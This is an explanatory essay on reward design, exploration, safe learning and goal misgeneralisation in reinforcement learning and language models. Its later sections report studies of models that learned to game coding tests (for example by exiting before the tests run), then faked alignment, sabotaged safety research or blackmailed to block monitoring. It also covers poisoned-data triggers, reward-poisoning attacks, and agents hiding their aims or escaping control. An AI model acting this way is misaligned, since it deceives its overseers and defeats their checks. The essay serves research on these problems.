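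For one common bonus based on how often the agent has seen each observation, every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. Two bonuses for surprising observations have the same effect. These results cover only policies that maximise the bonus, so a learner might still inspect the machine at some point during training.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

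Instead of relying on exploration, a designer can add intermediate rewards as hints, which is called *reward shaping*. The hints may have side effects, as with the runner who alternated between slow and fast days. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid them. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

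$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run that starts in s₀, the discounted hints add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because the potential of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies stay in the same order.

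For the lock, the potential could be the number of correct presses so far, and 0 once the attempt is over. Without discounting, each correct press before the last gives the agent a hint of 1. A wrong press after 12 correct ones gives a hint of −12, which cancels the earlier hints. The last correct press also cancels the earlier hints, but it brings the reward for opening the lock. The hints add up to 0 in every attempt, yet the agent gets immediate evidence about most presses.

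Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only hints based on potentials are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The best possible potential is the value of each state under the best policy, V\*. With this potential, the reward and hint add up to 0 on average for the best action and to a negative number for any worse action. This is almost the same as a reward that gives 0 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, except that each penalty equals the value lost by the mistake. A perfect hint is therefore about as hard to write as a list of the right actions.

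Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives the hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with the potentials as its estimates. This kind of shaping therefore gives the learner prior knowledge.

Gupta and colleagues calculated how much exploration imperfect hints can save. They assume the designer has a rough estimate of each state's value, and that the true value is at most β times the estimate. Suppose the best route from a fork in a maze is worth 10, the estimate for the left corridor is 4, and β is 2. The left corridor is then worth at most 8, so the learner can abandon it after enough visits to the entrance, without exploring the rest. If β were 3, the corridor could be worth as much as 12, so the learner would have to explore further.

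Their algorithm uses the estimates in two ways. It caps the learner's own estimates at β times the hint, which rules out whole regions, and it gives smaller exploration bonuses in states that the hints value less. They prove a limit on the *regret*, the total reward that the learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. The main part of this limit grows with

$$\sqrt{\text{states not ruled out} \times \text{actions} \times \text{attempts}}.$$

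If the hints rule out 99% of the states, this part becomes ten times smaller. The learner then needs about a hundredth as many attempts for the same guarantee on its average loss per attempt. This estimate ignores a smaller term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

In simulated mazes, the hints helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because they ruled out the other half. They helped much less when the agent started at one end and could only go towards the goal. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially in the corridors. These experiments show how much good hints can help, but they don't show how to get them, because Gupta and colleagues made theirs by solving each maze and then distorting the correct values at random.

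### Rewards for limited learners

Potential-based hints preserve the best policy, but a limited learner may never find it, so the designer may do better with a reward that has a different best policy.

Suppose a robot that plans three moves ahead comes to a frozen pond where the ice would break on its fourth move. The designer only wants the robot to stay out of the water and doesn't mind it walking on ice. If the reward penalises falling in, the robot doesn't foresee the fall and takes the short cut across the ice. If the reward penalises stepping on ice, the robot walks round the pond. The second reward misrepresents what the designer cares about, but this robot behaves better with it. A robot that could plan ten moves ahead would do better with the first reward, since it would foresee the fall here and still cross ponds with solid ice.

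Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that many reward functions can outperform the obvious one for a task, even in simple problems. Researchers in this line of work treat the reward as one more setting of the agent, like its learning rate or how far ahead it plans. If U scores the agent's whole history by the designer's own objective, the best reward function is

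$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{history}) \mid \text{this agent learns from } R\,\right].$$

An agent with no limitations could use U as its reward. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) note that a different reward can partly make up for an agent's limitations, such as too little computing power to plan perfectly. Animals are an example. In Byrnes's account, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but the finch's brain rewards it for singing well.

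OpenAI's engineers trained agents to win the video game Dota 2. Their usual reward combined many signals from the game, with weights chosen by people who knew it well. When they gave an agent only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and made little progress for part of the training.

This makes it harder to find the best reward for a limited learner, because the designer has to know how the learner learns as well as what it should do. A reward that suits one learner may also not suit its successor.

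### Changing the reward as the learner improves

The most useful extra reward also changes during training. In one environment from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), an agent moves along a line and is rewarded for reaching the goal only if it has already picked up a key. An extra reward for picking up the key helps an agent that walks past it, but not one that already picks it up and then goes the wrong way.

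Devidze describes three ways to design such rewards. A teacher who knows the best policy can write one reward for all of training. The teacher can also revise the reward as the learner's policy changes, so learners with different habits get different rewards. Or the agent can adjust its own reward without a teacher, using what it finds while exploring. The first two methods speed up learning but don't discover the behaviour, because the teacher must already know it.

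In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied how much faster this kind of steering can be. In their model, an attacker who can read a Q-learner's Q-table changes the learner's reward by at most Δ at each step to make it learn a particular policy. They note that the same methods could help a teacher.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and in one state the action the attacker wants is worth 1 less than the best action. An attacker who can change each reward by up to Δ can move a value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ. If Δ is below 0.05, the attacker can't raise one value and lower the other by enough to close the gap, so the learner never settles on the wanted action. If Δ is above 0.95, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can succeed even with changes that depend only on the state and action. Their theory doesn't determine whether an attacker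 can succeed between these limits.

An attacker who makes a fixed change to the rewards has to wait until the learner happens to reach the states that matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive attack, in which the attacker first rewards the learner for going to the most distant state where the attacker wants a different action. There the attacker gives just enough reward to make the learner's estimate for the wanted action the highest, then moves on to the next state. In a grid, the time this takes grows polynomially with the number of states if the attacker wants to control only a few of them and Δ is large enough. For fixed changes, they prove only an upper limit, which grows exponentially.

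They tested both methods on a row of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wanted the agent to keep walking into the wall at the left-hand end. Over the first 100,000 steps, the agent lacked the policy the attacker wanted for an average of 9,430 steps with fixed changes of up to 0.2, and an average of only 30 steps with adaptive changes of up to 1.

This comparison isn't fair by itself because the two limits differ. In a separate test with the same generous limit for both, the time for the best fixed changes found grew roughly exponentially as the row got longer, while the time for adaptive changes grew in proportion to the row's length. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive changes had no advantage.

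For a very simple learner, this confirms Byrnes's suspicion that the right reward signal might depend on what the agent is thinking at that moment. The attacker can calculate the signal because the learner's "thoughts" are a table of numbers, and the attacker knows exactly how each reward will change the table.

### How much information a reward carries

Information theory sets a minimum training time, however well the learner explores. Suppose there are 1,000 states with four actions each, and any combination of actions could be the one we want. Picking one action out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so specifying the whole policy takes 2,000 bits. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, so the learner needs at least 2,000 attempts.

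A pass/fail reward carries a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If attempts pass with probability p, the average information per attempt is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If one attempt in 1,000 passes, each pass/fail result gives the learner about 0.011 bits of information on average. A pass gives about 10 bits but is rare, and a failure gives almost none because the learner could have predicted it. At that average rate, the learner needs at least 175,000 attempts.

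The same formula explains why the learner needs about a billion attempts to open the lock. The combination contains 30 bits, but each attempt has only a one in 2³⁰ chance of success, so it provides about 29 billionths of a bit.

The pass rate usually rises as the learner improves, so each attempt becomes more informative until about half the attempts pass. Designers can speed this up by starting with easier tasks. Rewarding each action can also give the learner more information than a single reward for the whole attempt. But someone has to choose the easier tasks or judge each action.

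This calculation assumes that the learner starts with no information about the wanted policy and gets all of it from the reward. If it starts with this information for 900 of the 1,000 states, it needs only 200 more bits, which take at least 17,500 attempts at the same pass rate. Real learners usually need many more attempts than the minimum because they don't extract all the information from each reward.

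### Language models do not start from nothing

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. By then, the model already knows much of what it needs. If a base model gives the right answer one time in eight, the reward has to supply only about 3 bits of information to pick out that answer, however long the answer is.

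As we saw earlier, with a penalty strength β of 0.1, a reward only 0.1 × ln(10¹²) ≈ 2.8 higher than the others raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one half. But as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, the expected number of samples before an answer appears is 1 divided by its probability. At the starting probability, that is a trillion samples, or about 32 years at 1,000 samples a second.

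In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its adjusted reward is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the successful attempt becomes more likely. If all eight fail, every adjusted reward is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

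Lee and colleagues tested GRPO with groups of 8 to 64 attempts, using a model with four billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. They also tested their own method, NudgeRL, which adds a short strategy, such as "generating functions", to the problem. A separate model suggests two strategies for each problem, and nobody checks whether they are useful. An extra training term helps the model apply what it has learned when it isn't given a strategy.

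| Training | Attempts per problem | Average accuracy | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.2% | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0% | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 |

NudgeRL achieved nearly the same accuracy as the best GRPO run with about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the computation. The suggestions help because they change which answers the model tries. If a method appears in one in 10,000 ordinary attempts but in one in 50 when the prompt mentions it, the learner finds it 200 times sooner with the same reward.

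### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If a model can learn only from answers it already produces, reinforcement learning might only make some of those answers more frequent. Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in 2025, using *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports their finding that standard reinforcement learning often improved pass@1, but at large k the trained models could solve no more problems than their base models, and sometimes fewer.

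For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90%, but the model stops using the unusual method that solved B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on the user. Someone who wants one reliable answer is better off with the trained model, but a user with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model. Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, since a model that guesses at random among 100 possible numerical answers would probably hit the correct one at least once in 500 attempts.

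Contrary to Yue and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports experiments supporting a mechanism for this, in which the model gets better at small steps it can already do and can then combine them into long solutions that the base model never produced.

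Training on easier problems can make a long solution much easier to reach. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about one time in eight. A few hundred samples from the base model would almost certainly miss that solution, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

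Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives some probability to nearly every text, so it already has almost every ability if any nonzero probability counts. A designer with a deadline needs a stricter definition, in which an ability is something the model does often enough to be useful, and by that definition reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens in trained models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lists evidence that most of a trained model's reasoning ability is already in the base model. Base models can already check their work and go back to correct mistakes, and one group found that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models when to do so. Another group found that starting a model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the Qwen3 models, recovered much of the benefit of training.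 In its own tests on hard competition problems, the paper compares several explanations and attributes the gain from training to a few decisions that the base model would not make. It studies only one trained model, so other models or longer training might give a different result.

Both sides agree that a model gets no useful signal from a problem if all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that such problems need some outside structure before rewards can help. A designer could provide easier versions of the problem, suggest strategies or show the model worked solutions. Like rewarding each press of the lock, this requires someone to know something about the route to the answer.

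The base model also affects which rewarded behaviour the learner finds first. Suppose a coding task has an honest solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts and a loophole that appears once in 100, and both pass the tests and earn the same reward. The learner will almost certainly learn the loophole. In 64 attempts, the model has a 47% chance of finding the loophole and a 0.06% chance of finding the honest solution. If training then raises the loophole to 99% of attempts and reduces everything else in proportion, the honest solution appears about once in ten million attempts.

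## What if the outcome cannot be experienced in training?

Byrnes first considered teaching an AGI "don't kill all humans" by letting it experience the reward. He rejected this because the penalty would arrive too late. More training time doesn't solve the problem and often makes it worse.

### A penalty after the last lesson

If an action destroys the learner, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because the only agent that receives it never acts again.

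Suppose an agent knows nothing about a fatal action and tries it by chance once in 10,000 hours on average. It has a 90% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours, a 37% chance of surviving 10,000, and a chance of about one in 22,000 of surviving 100,000. The agent learns nothing about the action from the extra hours, because it survives only until it tries it.

If the damage is limited to one agent, other agents can learn from it. If a company with 1,000 delivery robots loses one in a canal, it can train the other 999 on a record of the accident. This would not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to use the record.

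*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. For any learning method, there is a version of the world in which the agent has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly.

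### An agent that has to try everything

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that more sophisticated learners face a similar requirement. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including those with traps and no resets. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in all of these environments, its expected future reward approaches the most it could get from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

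Their theorem assumes that the agent can't reach a "heaven" where it gets near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent will never again get a recognisable opportunity with a fixed minimum chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this inability incapacitation, because an agent that can act with ordinary freedom in the real world could always find some way to destroy itself.

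The proof works because the agent can never rule out a large reward from trying an action again. Suppose it has pressed an unmarked button ten times and never presses it again. Some computable environment would have looked the same so far but would give maximal reward forever after the eleventh press. An agent that is sure to become optimal in that environment has to press again. The same argument applies after 100 presses, and to longer plans. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

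One of the three researchers remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent eventually would have.

The theorem concerns infinite time and agents that must succeed in every computable environment. It doesn't apply to an agent that gives up that guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% prior belief that the second action never gives a reward, it is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop, and it will never find out if the action would have started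 giving rewards at step 101.

A designer therefore has to choose between an agent that avoids some risks but may miss the best behaviour, and one that is certain to learn the best behaviour in every world but will eventually take every risk that remains open to it.

### Leaving the risks to a mentor

The usual solution is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes defers to a mentor, a person or program the designer already trusts. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

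They tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs, a bad guess about something unfamiliar could still destroy it.

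Cohen and Hutter (2020) deal with this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* by making the agent assume the worst. The agent considers the most probable models of the world that together cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause an event of a chosen class, even if the designer never thought of that event. The calculation is intractable in general, so the proof is about an ideal agent.

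A newer proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), simplifies the pessimism. It describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar routine earns 0.9. An untried scheme would earn 1, but the agent believes it has a 2% chance of leading to −100 forever. The agent therefore values the scheme at 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 and stays with the routine. If the best value it can foresee falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

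This penalty affects the agent's behaviour even though the agent never receives it, because the designer has put it into the agent's initial beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the part of the agent that maximises reward never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it. An event is simple in this sense if a short program could recognise it from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. It isn't obvious that human extinction would count as simple.

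The agent also needs the mentor for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule in the performance theorem, the mentor would still act on about 70% of steps around the millionth step, and on about 4% around the trillionth. A schedule that relies less on the mentor might work in practice, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

An agent might learn to manage without its mentor sooner if an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes. With this assumption alone, an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless, the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's own goes to zero.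 The total matters because even an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. Its guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If each situation is a point in n dimensions, the limit on the agent's total loss grows with the number of steps T as

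$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Reducing the guaranteed average loss per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and 10²² times as many with ten.

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a mentor is the reference model, which the trained model is penalized for straying from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference model that imitates a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model may give a probability of one in 1,000 to an action the person would never take, because it is uncertain. The penalty for that action is then only about 7β, which a modest reward can outweigh. A pessimistic imitator would follow the rule "Don't do anything I might never do". Sometimes this rules out every action and the agent has to ask the person, so the need for human oversight may never end.

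An agent could also check whether an action is reversible before taking it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a "reversibility shield" for learning without resets. The shield estimates the chance of returning to the starting conditions after an action, and overrides the agent if it is too low. But the estimate depends on an oracle that labels the states with no way back, so someone has to know what the traps are, just as someone has to supply a safe mentor or a prior belief in hidden dangers.

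### Training in a simulation

Zuo suggested developing the AGI in a simulated environment, where mistakes would do proportionally less harm. This solves the problem of timing, because the agent could wipe out a simulated humanity 1,000 times and receive the penalty each time.

Byrnes supported plenty of testing in simulation but called the idea "an intriguing research direction" and not yet a solution. The real world is much bigger and more open than any simulation, so motives that develop in simulation may not carry over as the designer expects. Zuo accepted this but replied that all training has the same weakness. Even people, animals and plants don't always develop well in the real environment, and perhaps no solution rules out error.

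Zuo is right that we can't expect certainty. But a failure rate that is acceptable in a garden may be far too high for an AGI, because a gardener can replace a plant that fails to thrive.

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should be able to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. This works partly because childhood takes place in the same world as adult life. An AGI trained in a simulation might notice differences between the simulation and the real world, and behave differently in each.

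### Two rewards that agree until it matters

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares. In training, a coin always lies on the rightmost square. One possible reward function gives 10 points for getting the coin, and another gives 10 points for reaching the rightmost square.

| Level | The agent goes | Reward for the coin | Reward for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin on the right | Right | 10 | 10 |
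| Training: coin on the right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| New: coin on the left | Right | 0 | 10 |
| New: coin on the left | Left | 10 | 0 |

In training, the two rewards give the same number after every step. A learner that makes the same random choices under either reward therefore receives the same corrections and ends up with the same policy, even after a billion levels. The designer's choice between the two rewards can't affect where the learner goes when the coin is on the left, which depends on how it generalises.

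If the coin lies on the left in 2% of the training levels, always going right earns 9.8 on average and following the coin earns 10, so the learner has an incentive to follow the coin.

The number of policies that fit the training can be enormous. If there are 1,000 situations with two actions each, and training determines the right action in 900 of them, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ policies that fit, differing only in the other 100 situations.

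Likewise, a simulation that penalises killing people gives identical rewards to "never kill anyone" and "never kill anyone in a simulation". A designer can't include real catastrophes in 2% of training the way they can move the coin in 2% of the levels.

### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate this failure in trained agents, using neural networks that learned simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

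Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. This differs from reward hacking because the reward function was correct and gave reward only for getting the coin.

An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests, which used up keys, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

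Varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a later replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without receiving any reward there.

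These agents were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers knew in advance which feature to vary. In a larger system, the designer may not know which of many features the agent has learned to pursue.

### How rewarded cheating spreads in language models

In language models, the effects of training can spread far beyond the behaviour the developer rewarded. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

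In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat in coding environments with exploitable flaws, and then also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

Changing the instructions during training largely prevented this. When the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour didn't follow. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried.

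Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about tricks such as ending the program before the tests run. They then tested whether it would, for example, blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes, but those that had learned to cheat under an inoculation prompt behaved about as well as models that had never cheated.

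In both cases the tests rewarded the same cheating, but a sentence or two in the prompt changed what else the model learned. This is probably because the model already associates cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat weakens that association. If so, a designer can't predict the learned motive from the reward function alone.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. A model's stated views on a behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will learn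 when that behaviour is rewarded.

These results come from a few runs of one model, and the remedy may not work everywhere. In another 2026 replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested.

Remedies can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Its answers were also harmless when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

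The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when a prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Models could still fail in this way after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Some prompts also triggered misalignment in models trained with inoculation prompts, including prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning.

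Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, not by reinforcement learning, so the effect may be weaker with rewards. It was weaker, though still present, when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they usually would in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment that depended on context in a model after corrective training. Testing such a model only with ordinary questions can miss the misalignment, just as testing the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the end can't show whether it learned to seek the coin or the end of the level.

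### Does the agent come to want the reward?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent's motives can differ from its reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and doesn't automatically make the agent care about reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

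Turner argues that training selects for wanting reward no more strongly than for wanting anything else that always comes with reward. This is his answer to the objection that training should produce agents that want reward, because it selects the agents that get the most of it. If the agent gets its reward at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects. In the row of five squares, "make the evaluator output a high number" is a third aim that fits the training as well as the other two. Evolution similarly selected animals for leaving descendants without making that their aim.

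He concedes that some people do seem to care about reward for its own sake. He also concedes that if an agent trains on many different tasks, thoughts about reward may grow stronger because they are useful in all of them. In 2023 he added that the essay is about *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world.

Critics can reply that reward and the things that usually accompany it often occur separately even during training. Suppose a camera scores the robot's work and misses some of the binned rubbish in 5% of rounds, unless the robot holds it up to the lens first. A robot that cares only about tidiness earns the reward in 95% of rounds, while one that cares about the camera's score earns it in all of them, so training favours the second robot. A more capable learner will find more such differences, and pursuing the score works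 in every task. Ebtekar and Cohen cite researchers who argue that a capable enough reward maximiser would take control of its own reward channel.

The coding experiments support part of each view. When models could pass the tests without solving the problem, training favoured passing the tests, as the critics would expect. But the same reward led to different motives under different instructions, which fits Turner's view better. Neither result shows that the models cared about reward itself.

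Byrnes agrees that an agent's aims can differ from its reward, but he finds this worrying. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he considers agents that use a learned value function to judge plans before carrying them out. Training makes this function approximate the reward, but the two can differ for new kinds of plan. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which someone who had designed their reward function would see as tampering. Once an agent has edited its reward function or copied itself out of its developers' control, it is too late to correct the agent.

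Developers also learn by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time. He argues that it will fail when an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its aims until the developers can no longer switch it off.

If Turner is right, the designer doesn't need the agent to experience a penalty for extinction. Nobody has experienced human extinction, yet most people strongly oppose it because they care about other people. A designer could try to reward acts of care in ordinary situations and hope the motive extends to extraordinary ones. But Byrnes thinks such motives in people come largely from innate social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that reproduces them.

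If the critics are right that the agent aims at reward, it can avoid a penalty it has never received, as long as it can predict that penalty. The designer would then have to get the reward right in every situation the agent could bring about, including those where the agent controls the evaluator and no penalty would follow whatever it did.

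## Can the evaluator judge what it has to reward?

An agent can't learn from a catastrophe that ends its training, but an evaluator could penalise plans that would lead to one. Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks of blowing up the sun. The evaluator recognises that this thought makes human extinction slightly more likely, and gives a negative reward before the AGI acts.

He objects that such an evaluator would have to understand both the world and the agent's thoughts. It would then be an AGI itself, and someone would have to decide what to reward it for. He is pessimistic about towers of AGIs that supervise other AGIs, though he acknowledges that people who expect AGI to have a different design disagree.

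Some researchers hope to build the evaluator gradually, or to have AI systems expose each other's mistakes. In theory, either method lets a weak evaluator reward correct answers to questions far beyond its own ability, but real evaluators make errors, and an agent trying to score highly tends to find them.

### Training the judges in stages

In *reward modelling*, people judge samples of an agent's behaviour, a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on those predictions as rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) points out that a suitable reward exists in theory, because the designer could reward the agent every few steps if its history so far is acceptable.

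Like the earlier reward for a whole history, this one depends entirely on someone being able to recognise acceptable behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward model might be too small to represent this reward, need too much data to learn it, or generalise wrongly.

*Recursive reward modelling* is a proposed method for training agents on tasks that people can't judge unaided. People first train an assistant whose work they can judge. That assistant helps them judge a more capable agent, which then helps them judge the next. For example, without help, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel before rewarding it. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, and each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel.

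If this works, people form the bottom level of Byrnes's tower, and each level needs only a little help from the one below. The approach assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to work out, but they expect it to hold if the agent also has to explain its answer. The evaluation must also cover everything that matters. For example, the agent may learn to plagiarize if no assistant checks for it.

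They leave open whether errors accumulate. Suppose each stage adds new errors in 2% of judgements. If the checks at each stage also halve the errors from the stage before, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If each old error instead leads to 1.5 errors at the next stage, the rate is 26% after five stages and nearly 100% after eight.

Recursive reward modelling answers only part of Byrnes's objection, because its main assumption is about outcomes, and his evaluator has to judge a plan before there is any outcome. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects, such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem, among the reasons people can't judge a task directly. The assistants would have to forecast these effects, and forecasting what a plan will do may be as hard as making the plan.

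### Letting two agents argue

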